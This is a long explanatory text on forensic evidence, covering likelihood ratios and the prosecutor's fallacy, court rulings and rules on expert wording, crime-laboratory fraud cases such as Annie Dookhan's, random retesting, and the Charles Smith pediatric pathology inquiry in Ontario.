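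### One ratio in two cases

Suppose the person who shot the shopkeeper also left some blood, which has decayed too far to yield a full DNA profile. The laboratory recovers a partial profile that one person in 1,000 shares, and the suspect has it. The probability that the profiles would agree is 1 if the blood is his and 0.001 if it is somebody else's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000.

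In one version of the case, a witness has already persuaded the jurors that the blood is as likely as not to be the suspect's. Their prior odds are 1 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes their posterior odds 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9 percent.

In another version, the blood is the only evidence, and it could have come from the suspect or any of 100,000 other people in the city. The prior odds are 1 to 100,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. Counting people gives the same answer, because about 100 of the other 100,000 would share the profile and nothing distinguishes the suspect from them.

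A prosecutor who tells the jury that there is only one chance in 1,000 that the blood is somebody else's commits the prosecutor's fallacy. One in 1,000 is the probability that the profiles would agree if the blood were somebody else's. In the second version, the probability that the blood is somebody else's, given that the profiles agree, is 99 percent. The mistake is easy to miss because it gives almost the right answer in the first version.

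Experts can commit the fallacy too. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues point out in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (2011) that an examiner commits it by testifying that a shoe "probably made" a mark. That probability depends on the prior odds, which the examiner doesn't know.

### How mistakes limit the value of a match

The example assumed that the laboratory never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it wrongly reports a match in one of every 200 comparisons of samples from different people. If the blood is somebody else's, the laboratory could now report a match because of a coincidence, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or a mistake, with a probability of 1 in 200. The combined probability is about 6 in 1,000, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to about 167.

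Even if only one person in a billion shared the profile, the ratio would still be no more than 200, because nearly all false matches would come from mistakes. A reported match can't have a likelihood ratio higher than one divided by the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate in the FBI's fingerprint study, six in 4,083, limits the ratio to about 680. For cartridge cases, the FBI and Ames rate limits it to about 108. These limits come from averages over volunteers, so a particular examiner's match could be worth more or less.

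### Putting the ratio into words

Experts often turn the ratio into a phrase, either because they have no firm figures or because they expect jurors to find words easier. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to bring nearly sixty European laboratories to one approach based on likelihood ratios. Under the guideline, an examiner compares two propositions, usually the prosecution's and the defense's, and reports how strongly the findings support one over the other. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give a verbal scale based on it:

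| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition over the second |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | None for either |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| 1 million or more | Extremely strong |

The examiner is supposed to estimate the two probabilities first, divide one by the other, and then look up the phrase that matches the ratio. An examiner who starts by choosing a phrase may never ask how likely the findings would be if the defendant were innocent.

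The boundaries are arbitrary, and other scales use different ones. A juror also cannot multiply prior odds by a word like "strong." To avoid this problem, SWGDAM (2025), a working group on forensic DNA analysis, recommends that American DNA laboratories report the likelihood ratio itself, whichever side it favors.

### The English shoeprint ruling

In *R v T* (2010), England's Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction that rested partly on shoeprints. Redmayne and colleagues reconstruct the prosecution expert's calculation. About 20 percent of the shoes in his laboratory's database had the same sole pattern as the marks, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. He thought about half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. After accounting for size and damage, he reached a combined ratio of roughly 100 and reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view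 that the defendant's Nike shoes had made the marks.

Neither his report nor his testimony included any of this arithmetic. Under cross-examination he instead gave national sales figures, which were about 786,000 pairs with that sole over ten years and some 300 million pairs of sports shoes over seven. Those figures made the pattern seem to occur in one shoe in several hundred rather than one in five, so the jury heard only the numbers that were worse for the defendant.

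The court criticized the expert for not disclosing his reasoning, and hardly anyone disagreed. It also held that his data were too unreliable for a calculation, since the database contained 8,122 shoes and people in Britain bought 42 million pairs a year. It said experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. It preferred "could have made," which it considered more precise than "moderate support."

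"Could have made" is less precise. It is true of every shoe with the right sole, however common, and jurors may assume that prosecutors would not mention the shoe unless it probably made the mark. Redmayne and colleagues also defend the database. They argue that pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, and that shoes seized from suspects may be a better comparison than national sales. They add that a conclusion of moderate support needs less data than one of very strong support. These replies are persuasive about the sole pattern, but the expert's figures for wear and damage depended much more on his own judgment.

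The court did allow footwear examiners to give firmer opinions from experience in suitable cases, as long as they used no formula. Its model was a 2009 case on facial comparison. The judges in that case had recognized that the experts' sliding scale of expressions had no numerical basis, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Dlugosz, R v Pickering & R v MDS* (2013). The law therefore accepted words with no numbers behind them while discouraging experts from using rough numbers that the other side could check. UK government guidance has since come to expect evaluative conclusions to take the form of a likelihood ratio instead, in numbers or words.

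### Missing data, and whose ratio it is

Many pattern fields have no good figures for how common a feature is, so examiners have to guess. Morrison and colleagues cite a test in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were off by an average of 20 percentage points. If an examiner thinks 5 percent of people write a letter a certain way and the true share is 25 percent, the likelihood ratio should be 4, not 20.

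Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, answer that an expert without figures should still ask how probable the findings are under each proposition. The case of Barry George, convicted of murdering the British television presenter Jill Dando, shows how this helps. A particle of gunshot residue in his pocket was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1 and the particle did not support either side, but the jury may well have thought it did. However, an expert who asks the right question can still guess the wrong answer, and a jury has no reason to trust the guess until somebody has tested the expert's estimates.

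In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), the NIST statisticians Lund and Iyer object that Bayes' rule tells a person how to update their own beliefs, so the likelihood ratio in the formula has to be the juror's own, not an expert's. The two may well differ, because any ratio depends on choices such as which other people might have left the evidence and which statistical model fits the data. Lund and Iyer want experts to show the range of ratios that different reasonable assumptions would produce.

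Gittelson and colleagues call this objection a straw man. They agree jurors must form their own view and say nobody has proposed otherwise. The expert explains the ratio, the other side cross-examines, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it. They add that the objection would apply equally to anything an expert tells a jury, and that courts already explore an expert's assumptions, sometimes in depth.

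They are probably right about the theory, but they are optimistic about the courtroom, given how rarely defense lawyers challenged the analysts in Garrett and Neufeld's transcripts. A juror who can't assess the statistical model has little basis for adjusting the ratio and will tend to either adopt it or ignore it. Lund and Iyer's range would at least show such a juror how much the ratio depends on the expert's choices.

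### How jurors understand the wording

Researchers can measure how testimony changes people's beliefs by asking each person for the odds of guilt before and after hearing it, then dividing the second figure by the first. The result is the likelihood ratio that the person in effect used, which researchers can compare with the one the expert gave.

*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. The expert stated the strength of the evidence either as a number or as its equivalent on a verbal scale. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, when the evidence was weak, mock jurors who heard a likelihood ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, but those who heard the same evidence called "weak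 or limited" support thought him less likely to be guilty.

Martire calls this the weak evidence effect. When a prosecution expert offers only weak support, people may infer that the prosecution has nothing better. That is not an unreasonable inference about the case as a whole, but it reverses what the expert meant. "Weak or limited" support for the defense could backfire in the same way.

Stronger words did not have the intended effect either. Slides about the experiments, from an Australian legal office called the NSW Public Defenders, show that the three verbal expressions changed people's odds by factors of 0.75 to 1.33, although the strongest expression stood for a ratio of 405,000. It is sensible to discount a match somewhat because the laboratory may have made a mistake, but even a 1 percent mistake rate would justify a factor close to 100.

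In an experiment described by CSAFE, participants read about a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The expert either made a flat identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and some participants received instructions about error rates. Participants gave more weight to fingerprints than to voices, but they relied on the fingerprints less after learning how often such comparisons go wrong, so error rates seem most useful for evidence people already trust.

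Researchers have not settled which wording works best. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested numerical likelihood ratios and concluded that the papers do not answer the question. The studies also tested phrases such as "strong support," which leave out the comparison of probabilities, but none tested a likelihood ratio in words, such as "the findings are much more probable if the shoe made the mark than if another shoe did." An earlier review that Morrison and colleagues quote found that jurors often undervalue forensic findings, and that they prefer to hear numbers but do not understand them well. Jurors do tend to put verbal expressions in roughly the right order of strength. NIST has held a workshop on the problem and plans a scientific review.

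### Attempts to control the wording

The U.S. Justice Department's uniform language for forensic testimony and reports forbids its experts to claim a zero error rate or "a reasonable degree of certainty." Capra, the evidence committee's reporter, wanted to bind every expert. He drafted a clause for Rule 702 that would require the party offering the testimony to show that the witness "does not overstate the conclusions that reasonably may be drawn."

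The committee rejected the proposal. The department had asked it to wait to see how the department's own language worked. Some members thought the existing rule already covered overstatement, and many feared endless disputes about vocabulary, such as whether a judge would have to strike the word "definitely" if a crash expert said that a driver "definitely" caused an accident. Lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants wrote in to complain.

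The compromise was the 2023 change to Rule 702(d), which requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method. The change also allowed the committee to add a note about forensic testimony, which the department, Capra and a judge negotiated word by word. The note says that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty or a reasonable degree of scientific certainty if their method is subjective. It also says that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the error rate before they admit the testimony. The note makes an exception where the law governing a claim requires an opinion to a particular degree of certainty.

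In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra explains why the Justice Department's language is not enough. A defendant can do nothing if a federal expert ignores it, a later administration can drop it, and it does not cover the state examiners who often testify about firearms in federal trials. It also lets an expert announce a "source identification," as long as the expert does not claim to have excluded every other source. People explained to Capra at four meetings how a source identification differs from a match, but he never understood the difference. He considers the term an overstatement whenever the method is subjective and prone to error.

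For marks left by tools, the department defines the term as "extremely strong support" for a common source, but says that this is the examiner's opinion and has no statistical basis. On the European scale, extremely strong support begins at a likelihood ratio of one million. Given the false-positive rate in the FBI and Ames study, a cartridge-case match has a likelihood ratio of at most about 108, which is moderately strong support on the same scale.

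## Fabricated results in crime laboratories

Rules about how an expert words a conclusion assume that the expert did the test. Some experts never did, and a reliability hearing is unlikely to expose them. Chemists have long identified cocaine by gas chromatography-mass spectrometry, and hardly anyone disputes that the method works. A chemist who skips the test and writes "cocaine" benefits from the method's good reputation. Under Rule 702, the judge could exclude the result because nobody applied the method, but usually the only evidence of what happened is the chemist's own paperwork. Defense lawyers also have the least reason to question a result when the method is well established.

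### Results that DNA testing contradicted

Fred Zain tested blood and semen for the West Virginia State Police until 1989, then took a similar job in San Antonio, Texas. His testimony helped convict Glen Woodall of sexual assault in 1987. DNA testing later cleared Woodall, and his lawsuit against the state led to an inquiry into Zain's work. In 1993 West Virginia's highest court accepted the inquiry's findings, which covered ten years. Zain had reported testing several items when he had tested only one, presented inconclusive results as conclusive, and altered records. Colleagues had complained that he recorded results from test plates that looked blank, but his superiors did nothing.

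The court declared all of Zain's evidence unreliable, which opened more than 100 convictions to challenge. Prosecutors in both states charged him, but no jury convicted him before he died in 2002.

Joyce Gilchrist, a chemist for the Oklahoma City police from 1980 to 2001, worked on about 3,000 cases and helped send 23 people to death row. She mostly claimed matches that the hairs or body fluids did not support. In the case of Curtis McCarty, who spent years on death row, she first recorded hairs as unlike his, then changed her notes to call them a possible match. The hairs later disappeared.

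Another chemist complained about Gilchrist to a professional association in 1987, and Oklahoma's highest criminal court criticized her testimony in 1988, but the police later promoted her. They fired her in 2001, after DNA testing cleared Jeffrey Pierce of a rape for which he had served 15 years. She denied wrongdoing and never faced criminal charges. Some of her errors may have come from incompetence, which is hard to tell from fraud when the method depends on an examiner's visual judgment.

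### Annie Dookhan

DNA testing can't expose false drug reports like those of Annie Dookhan, who joined the Hinton laboratory, a state drug laboratory in Boston, in November 2003. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she later admitted that for two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them. She also admitted contaminating samples on purpose, at least a few times to turn a negative result into a positive one.

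The laboratory used two chemists for each sample. The first did preliminary tests and prepared a vial of the sample, and the second analyzed the vial's contents with the confirming instrument. The second chemist could test only what the first had put in the vial, so the confirming test was not a fully independent check.

Dookhan's output should have revealed her misconduct. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) compares her output with the next most productive chemist's.

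| Period | Samples Dookhan reported | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | about 3,640 |
| 2005 | 8,777 | about 3,640 |
| First half of 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

In 2004 she was already reporting more than twice as many samples as anyone else, so she may have started dry-labbing, or reporting results for tests she hadn't run, much earlier than she admitted.

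In December 2009 the supervisor of the evidence office alerted Charles Salemi, who ran the drug laboratory, to the number of samples Dookhan was processing. Salemi considered 150 to 350 samples a month normal, and Dookhan had processed 617. He suggested putting a senior chemist in her room, but his superior, Julianne Nassif, refused and ordered an audit of one month's paperwork. The auditors found some missing entries and concluded that Dookhan was rushing.

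They did not look at the instrument data. For one sample that Dookhan had called cocaine, two runs on the confirming instrument detected none, and a third showed a strong signal for it. Repeat runs often have innocent causes, such as a solution that is too weak, but someone should have asked why this sample was rerun.

Michael Lawler, a senior chemist, began secretly checking how much of the testing chemicals Dookhan used and how many microscope slides she threw away. When he took his suspicions to the chemists' union, an official warned him about defaming a colleague, and he stopped. Another chemist saw dozens of open, unlabeled vials lined up on Dookhan's bench. Two chemists found that she had forged their initials. Salemi treated one of these forgeries as more evidence that she was rushing.

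In June 2011 the evidence office discovered that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without signing for them. When supervisors next looked at the logbook, someone had filled in the blank lines with forged initials. Nassif and her own superior told nobody outside the building for more than five months. Dookhan kept testing for another month and continued to testify in court. The truth came out only after the state police took over the laboratory in July 2012 and two employees asked to speak to the new director in private. Dookhan confessed in August, and the governor closed the laboratory two days later.

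She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. She had worked on more than 40,000 cases and said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court therefore presumed serious misconduct in every case in which she had signed the drug certificate before the conviction. More than four years after the scandal broke, over 20,000 defendants in these cases still had not sought relief, and the court told prosecutors to drop every case they would not or could not retry. The court dismissed 21,587 cases in April 2017, according to its *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017).

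### Sonja Farak

Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's other public health drug laboratory, in Amherst, took drugs at work for nearly nine years. She stole them from samples police submitted and from the laboratory's standards, which are known drugs that chemists use for comparison. Depleted or diluted standards could affect her colleagues' results as well as her own. She was caught in January 2013 after a colleague could not find two samples. She pleaded guilty in 2014 and, NBC Boston reports, received an 18-month sentence.

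The state attorney general's office made the damage worse by withholding papers police had found in Farak's car, which showed that her drug use began earlier than prosecutors were telling the courts. In 2017 a judge found that two former assistant attorneys general had committed fraud. In 2018 the state's highest court ordered the dismissal of whole groups of cases. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which had petitioned for the dismissals, these included every methamphetamine case from Farak's years at the laboratory and every case the laboratory analyzed from 2009 on. WBUR's *More Than 24,000 Tainted Drug Convictions Tossed In Mass* (2019) gives the final count as more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases.

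### Yvonne Woods

Yvonne "Missy" Woods was a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years, and the police and prosecutors who relied on her knew her for clearing cases quickly. Investigators said she left samples out of tests or reports and sometimes retested a sample until she got the result she wanted. According to Davis Vanguard's *CBI Analyst Pleads Guilty to DNA Manipulation, Jeopardizing 1,000 Cases* (2026), in more than 30 sexual assault cases she reported finding no male DNA when some was present or when possible contamination called for another test. Such false reports can protect a rapist or hide evidence that would clear a suspect.

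Colleagues reported problems with Woods's work in 2014 and 2018. After the second report, she briefly went to therapy and then returned to casework, and the bureau told neither prosecutors nor defense lawyers. An intern reported concerns in September 2023. Woods retired that November, just before the bureau announced that it had found anomalies.

Prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies in January 2025. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On September 8, 2026, a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. According to Denver7's *A legacy of doubt*, her lawyer argued that the bureau had explicitly demanded productivity. The defense said she averaged 338 cases a year and handled about twice that many in a few of those years.

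According to Colorado Politics' *Missy Woods to be sentenced Tuesday* (2026), the bureau's review had found problems in 1,045 cases, about a tenth of those Woods had worked on, but its list may be incomplete. A court threw out Michael Clark's murder conviction in 2025 after an independent laboratory's results conflicted with some of Woods's, although the bureau had not counted his case as tainted. Prosecutors plan to retry him.

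In August 2026 another judge dismissed child sexual assault charges against Daniel Eatinger because of Woods's conduct and the bureau's failure to stop it. Eatinger's case was not on the list either. Prosecutors appealed to the Colorado Supreme Court, saying that Woods had altered nothing in his case. The bureau's director has said that the problem was confined to Woods and that the bureau could release more details once her prosecution ended.

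### Why inspections and announced tests missed them

Accreditation means that an outside body has checked a laboratory's procedures, training, equipment and records. The Hinton laboratory was never accredited, although a state commission recommended it in 2004 and put the annual cost at $10,000 to $25,000. Accreditation might have forced better supervision there. But Colorado's laboratory was accredited, and Woods kept working for years after the first warning. Inspectors mostly check whether a laboratory has sound procedures and orderly files, so they can miss an analyst who fabricates results but keeps the paperwork in order.

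Ordinary proficiency tests have a weakness that blind tests avoid: an analyst who knows that a sample is a test can do that one properly. Salemi's monthly audits had the same weakness because he told chemists which samples he planned to check, then had them repeat the preliminary tests while he watched. In 2009 he audited 61 of the laboratory's 23,322 samples. For part of 2011, Dookhan signed off on the audits, including those of her own samples.

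Her results also looked normal. She reported no drug in 3.8 percent of her samples, well within the laboratory's range of 2.2 to 8.5 percent. But her workload was already unusual in her first full year, and managers could have seen this by comparing figures they already had, which required no knowledge of chemistry.

### The right to question the analyst

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Massachusetts prosecutors used to prove that a powder was cocaine by giving the jury a signed certificate. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that using such certificates violated that right unless the analyst testified. The majority thought cross-examination would help expose dishonest and incompetent analysts. The certificates in that case came from the state institute where Dookhan worked.

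Prosecutors then called substitute witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so a colleague who had not done the tests read her notes and gave what the state called his independent opinion. The Court held that if a substitute's opinion depends on the absent analyst's statements being true, the prosecution is using those statements as evidence of what they assert. The right to confront witnesses covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made mainly as evidence for a prosecution, and the Court left open whether the notes were testimonial.

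Some lower courts have applied *Smith* firmly. In *State v. Clark* (2024), a North Carolina appeals court found that a substitute analyst's testimony in a drug case violated the defendant's rights. The Washington Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *State v. Hall-Haught* (2025) about testimony from a supervisor who had reviewed a colleague's blood test. Prosecutors may still be able to have a second analyst interpret an instrument's printout, because federal appeals courts held before *Smith* that raw output is not a witness's statement. But the printout shows only what was in the vial, not whether it came from the defendant's sample.

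A substitute analyst can report only what is in the notes, and invented notes can look the same as honest ones. A lawyer can at least ask the original analyst what she did, how many samples she handled that day, where she trained, and why a test was run three times. A frightened analyst may also admit the truth under oath or refuse to testify.

Dookhan's record shows how little cross-examination may achieve. She spent 201.5 hours on court appearances in 2010, and nobody exposed her. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, she falsely claimed under oath to have had special training from the FBI and other agencies. No laboratory supervisor attended her testimony. A defense lawyer sees one client's file, in which a single false result looks ordinary. If she worked 250 days that year, minus her time in court, she was reporting about 29 samples a day, but a lawyer would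 have needed the whole year's figures to know that. Defendants who plead guilty also give up the chance to question the analyst.

*Melendez-Diaz* indirectly helped expose Dookhan. Chemists had to spend more time in court, and everyone's output fell. Dookhan's soon recovered, and the evidence office supervisor then became suspicious.

### Retesting a random share

A laboratory could instead pick finished samples at random and have someone else retest them without warning the first analyst. If a share *f* of an analyst's reports are wrong and the laboratory retests the samples behind *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong report is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

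Suppose an analyst reports 6,466 samples in a year, as Dookhan did in 2010, but skips the test for half of them and reports that half as drugs. If 4 percent of the untested samples are something else, 2 percent of all her reports are wrong. A fabricator who guesses better might be wrong only 0.2 percent of the time.

| Share retested | Samples retested | Chance of detection if 2% are wrong | If 0.2% are wrong |
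|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (Salemi's rate in 2009) | 17 | 29% | 3% |
| 1% | 65 | 73% | 12% |
| 5% | 323 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 647 | almost 100% | 73% |

Retesting 5 percent of everything the Hinton laboratory analyzed in 2009 would have required about 1,170 extra tests, roughly a third of a productive chemist's annual work. This would have been a small burden compared with the dismissal of tens of thousands of cases.

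The lower error rate may be closer to the truth, because police usually have good reason to think that a powder is a drug, and a chemist who assumes they are right will usually be right too. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016) reports that an outside laboratory retested 609 samples, chosen because earlier runs had given inconsistent results. The laboratory confirmed the reported drug in 551, found no controlled substance in 11 and found a different one in seven, so about 3 percent of the reported results were clearly wrong. This is not Dookhan's error rate, because the samples came from all the chemists and investigators had already removed hundreds that passed a quick check with a handheld device, but it suggests that an analyst can skip many tests before a retest finds a wrong result.

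A single wrong result may look like an honest mistake, so the laboratory would need to retest more of the same analyst's work. It should also compare each report with the instrument's log, since a missing run shows that the analyst skipped the test, even if the guessed result was correct. Retesting has to happen soon, while the samples are still available. The inspector general had to drop 1,029 samples from the original list because police had destroyed them or could not supply them, or because the state police had already retested them.

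## Charles Smith and the Goudge inquiry

Charles Smith, a pathologist at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, was the leading authority on suspicious child deaths in Ontario, Canada, through the 1990s. Retesting can expose an analyst who skips the work, but Smith generally did his. He examined the bodies and tissue, then misread what he saw. Forensic pathology, which investigates deaths for the legal system, is a real branch of medicine, and a judge who asked whether the field was sound would have heard, correctly, that it was.

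### How he became the authority

Smith had trained in pediatric pathology, which deals mainly with childhood disease. He had no training in forensic pathology, which involves recognizing and dating injuries, nor did most of the Canadian pathologists who did forensic work. The United States and Britain had offered examinations in forensic pathology since the 1960s, but Canada offered none, and the prevailing Canadian view was that a children's pathologist should examine a dead child.

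*Dr. Smith and the Practice of Pediatric Forensic Pathology* (2008), from the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario, describes how Smith rose to prominence. He joined SickKids full time in 1981 and took on more autopsies than his colleagues, who were less interested in them. In 1992 the hospital and the chief coroner's office, which oversees death investigations in Ontario, made him the first director of a pediatric forensic unit. By his own estimate, he had worked on only 10 to 15 criminally suspicious deaths. The doctor who appointed him was not a forensic pathologist and could not judge his skills, and nobody else at the hospital wanted the job.

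Smith's reputation came more from his lectures to prosecutors, police officers and coroners than from his casework. In 1994 he told a court that he had probably performed more pediatric forensic autopsies than anyone else in Canada. Four years later he told another court that he was better qualified to assess a child's wounds than a pathologist with forensic training, who would mostly have seen adults. He eventually admitted that his own training had been "woefully inadequate."

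Stephen Goudge, the appeal judge who led the public inquiry into Smith's work, said in his *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report* (2008) that Smith had become a leading expert largely because nobody had the training and experience to "take him on." Defense lawyers also had few specialists in Canada to call, according to *Canadian Lawyer*.

In 1995 the chief coroner's office sent a memorandum telling coroners, pathologists and police to "think dirty" when a young child died unexpectedly, that is, to treat the death as possible abuse. The concern was reasonable, because smothering a baby may leave no marks. But suspicion is more useful to a detective deciding how hard to look than to a pathologist interpreting a faint mark, and experiments have since shown that background information can sway forensic examiners. The memorandum can't explain all of Smith's mistakes, because he made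 one of the worst two years earlier.

### Valin and her uncle

Valin Johnson, aged four, died in her bed in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, in June 1993. Her uncle, William Mullins-Johnson, had been babysitting that evening. A local pathologist performed the autopsy and asked Smith for a second opinion. Smith had never taken part in an autopsy on a sexually abused child, but he concluded that someone had strangled and sexually assaulted Valin. He testified to this in September 1994, and the jury convicted Mullins-Johnson of first-degree murder.

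Smith had relied on apparent bruising, including on the neck, and on a dilated anus. Both can appear in any body after death. He also reported ulceration, tearing and bleeding in the anal tissue, but reviewers later attributed these to the dissection or to preparing the tissue for the microscope. They found no evidence of sexual abuse and could not determine why Valin had died. CTV News' *Criminal cases in which Smith played a key role* reports that they concluded she died of natural causes, a firmer conclusion than the inquiry recorded.

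Other pathologists had agreed with Smith to varying degrees before the trial, but their second opinions did not protect Mullins-Johnson because they had the same gaps in training. A proper review also needed the tissue samples, which were missing until staff found them in Smith's office a decade after the trial. Mullins-Johnson spent more than 12 years in prison before an appeals court acquitted him in 2007.

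### Sharon and the dog

In June 1997 Smith examined Sharon, a seven-year-old girl from Kingston, Ontario, and concluded that she had bled to death from stab wounds. Police charged her mother, Louise Reynolds, with murder. At a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, Smith testified that scissors could have made the wounds. He dismissed the idea of a dog attack, although there had been a pit bull in the house.

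Christopher Milroy, a pathologist with forensic training, explained to the inquiry what Smith had missed.

| Feature | Smith's reading | Milroy's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the wounds | Stab wounds | Scraped and bruised, unlike wounds from a sharp weapon |
| Marks on the skin and skull | No sign of a dog's teeth | An arch like a dog's teeth on the skin, and a near circle of punctures in the skull |
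| Scalp | Cut, probably with scissors | Torn away |
| Wounds that seemed to have two points | Scissors | Uncertain, and scissors would typically leave two blunt edges |
| Location | Not considered | Mostly neck and upper arms, where a dog can grip; a stabber usually aims for the trunk |

The location of the wounds should have raised doubts about a stabbing. Sharon also had none of the wounds on her hands and forearms that are common when a victim tries to fend off a knife. Robert Wood, a forensic dentist and therefore the specialist most likely to notice teeth marks, also failed to recognize the bites. Smith pointed this out in his defense, but he had given his opinion months before prosecutors consulted Wood. Prosecutors withdrew the charge in 2001, after Reynolds had spent nearly two years in custody.

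Smith's opinions could also change from one month to the next. After two-year-old Jenna died in January 1997, he first told police that her abdominal injuries were only a few hours old, which implicated her babysitter. He later said they could be up to 24 hours old. Police took this to mean that the injuries were about a day old, and they charged her mother, Brenda Waudby, with murder. Prosecutors dropped that charge in 1999, but by then Waudby had pleaded guilty to abusing Jenna on an earlier occasion. The plea was based on rib fractures that Smith and other doctors thought were already healing. On review, the fractures showed no healing and had happened at about the time of death.

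### Forty-five cases

In 2005 a new chief coroner, Barry McLellan, ordered outside experts to review Smith's criminally suspicious cases from 1991 to 2001. They examined 45 and disputed his conclusions in 20. Courts had convicted someone in 12 of the 20 and had found the accused in another not criminally responsible because of mental disorder, according to Law Times' *Smith apologizes for mistakes*. The reviewers thought Smith had carried out the important examinations in all but one of the 45 cases, so the fault lay mostly in his interpretation.

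The reviewers examined all of Smith's work of this kind from those years, so their figure of 20 in 45, or 44 percent, is closer to a true error rate than any count based on exonerations. But a disputed opinion doesn't prove the accused was innocent, and little can be inferred from the figure about Smith's ordinary hospital work. Nobody reviewed other Ontario pathologists' cases in the same way for comparison, although the inquiry found that some of them had made the same errors.

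Most of the methods in earlier sections failed because nobody had shown that they worked for any practitioner. A study of forensic pathologists as a group might have produced respectable results and shown nothing about Smith. Someone had to check his own cases or ask what he was certified to do, and asking about his certification required no medical knowledge.

### The warnings

A judge had identified the problem with Smith's work before Smith became director. In 1989 police in Timmins, Ontario, charged a 12-year-old babysitter with manslaughter after a toddler named Amber died in her care. Smith believed the babysitter had shaken Amber to death, a kind of diagnosis that many doctors now dispute. The defense said Amber had fallen down stairs. Justice Patrick Dunn acquitted the babysitter in 1991, after a trial that stretched over almost two years. The Affected Families Group's *Final Closing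 Submissions* point out that Dunn's reasons raised serious concerns about Smith's dogmatism and lack of objectivity. Smith had not consulted a pediatric radiologist or a neurosurgeon before deciding how Amber died.

Goudge called Dunn's judgment prophetic, because most of the weaknesses it described reappeared in Smith's work over the next decade. The babysitter's father complained to the province's medical regulator. Smith told the regulator that Dunn had repeatedly said in private that he thought the girl was guilty, and Goudge found that this was a lie.

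Law Times' *Newsmakers* reports that coroners, police officers and prosecutors also took what Goudge called "a litany of concerns" to the chief coroner's office during the 1990s. The chief coroner, James Young, and his deputy, James Cairns, were responsible for overseeing Smith, but neither was a pathologist. Goudge found that they had protected Smith and played a large part in the failure of oversight. They depended on him because they had no one to replace him, and they relied on a reputation they had helped to build.

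The courts did little better. *The Role of the Court*, a chapter of Goudge's 2008 report, describes judges who often let Smith testify with little or no examination of his credentials. Smith also testified on subjects far from pathology, giving one court a profile of the typical baby shaker that included the time of day they were likely to strike. Experts usually went outside their expertise in testimony rather than in written reports, often because a lawyer had invited them to. Prosecutors could have avoided such questions, and defense lawyers could have objected to them.

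Patrick LeSage, a former chief justice of Ontario's main trial court, told the inquiry that in his long career he had rejected perhaps half a dozen experts because their conclusions had no basis. He admitted that he and the lawyers before him had often questioned experts too little. The AIDWYC and Mullins-Johnson Group, which represented wrongly convicted people at the inquiry, argued that the failure of these safeguards mattered at least as much as Smith's own failings. That seems right, since any large profession will include some overconfident people.

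### Canada's test for experts

Canada's Supreme Court set out the modern test in *R. v. Mohan* (1994), four months before Smith testified against Mullins-Johnson. A pediatrician accused of sexually assaulting teenage patients wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he did not fit the profile of a doctor who would do such things. The psychiatrist had treated three such doctors and knew of no research on them, so the trial judge excluded him, and the Supreme Court agreed. It required expert evidence to meet four conditions:

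1. It is relevant, and valuable enough to justify the time it takes and the risk of misleading the jury.
2. The judge or jury needs it to reach a sound conclusion.
3. No other rule of evidence excludes it.
4. The witness is properly qualified.

The list does not include reliability, but the Court said that a "novel" theory or technique needed special scrutiny. This suited psychological profiles but left a gap for testimony like Smith's, because autopsies were not novel. Later decisions narrowed the gap. In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Court drew on the Daubert factors and upheld the exclusion of another defense psychiatrist's testimony. In *R. v. Trochym* (2007), it excluded a prosecution witness's memories recovered under hypnosis and held that courts should re-examine even a familiar technique once someone challenges its assumptions.

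Goudge wanted judges to examine the reliability of all scientific evidence, new or old, including the particular opinion as well as the field. He thought testing could not verify a cause of death, so judges should ask whether the pathologist had recorded the evidence accurately, reasoned logically, considered other explanations and acknowledged any controversy. A judge could also admit only part of an opinion, letting a pathologist describe the injuries but not say what caused them.

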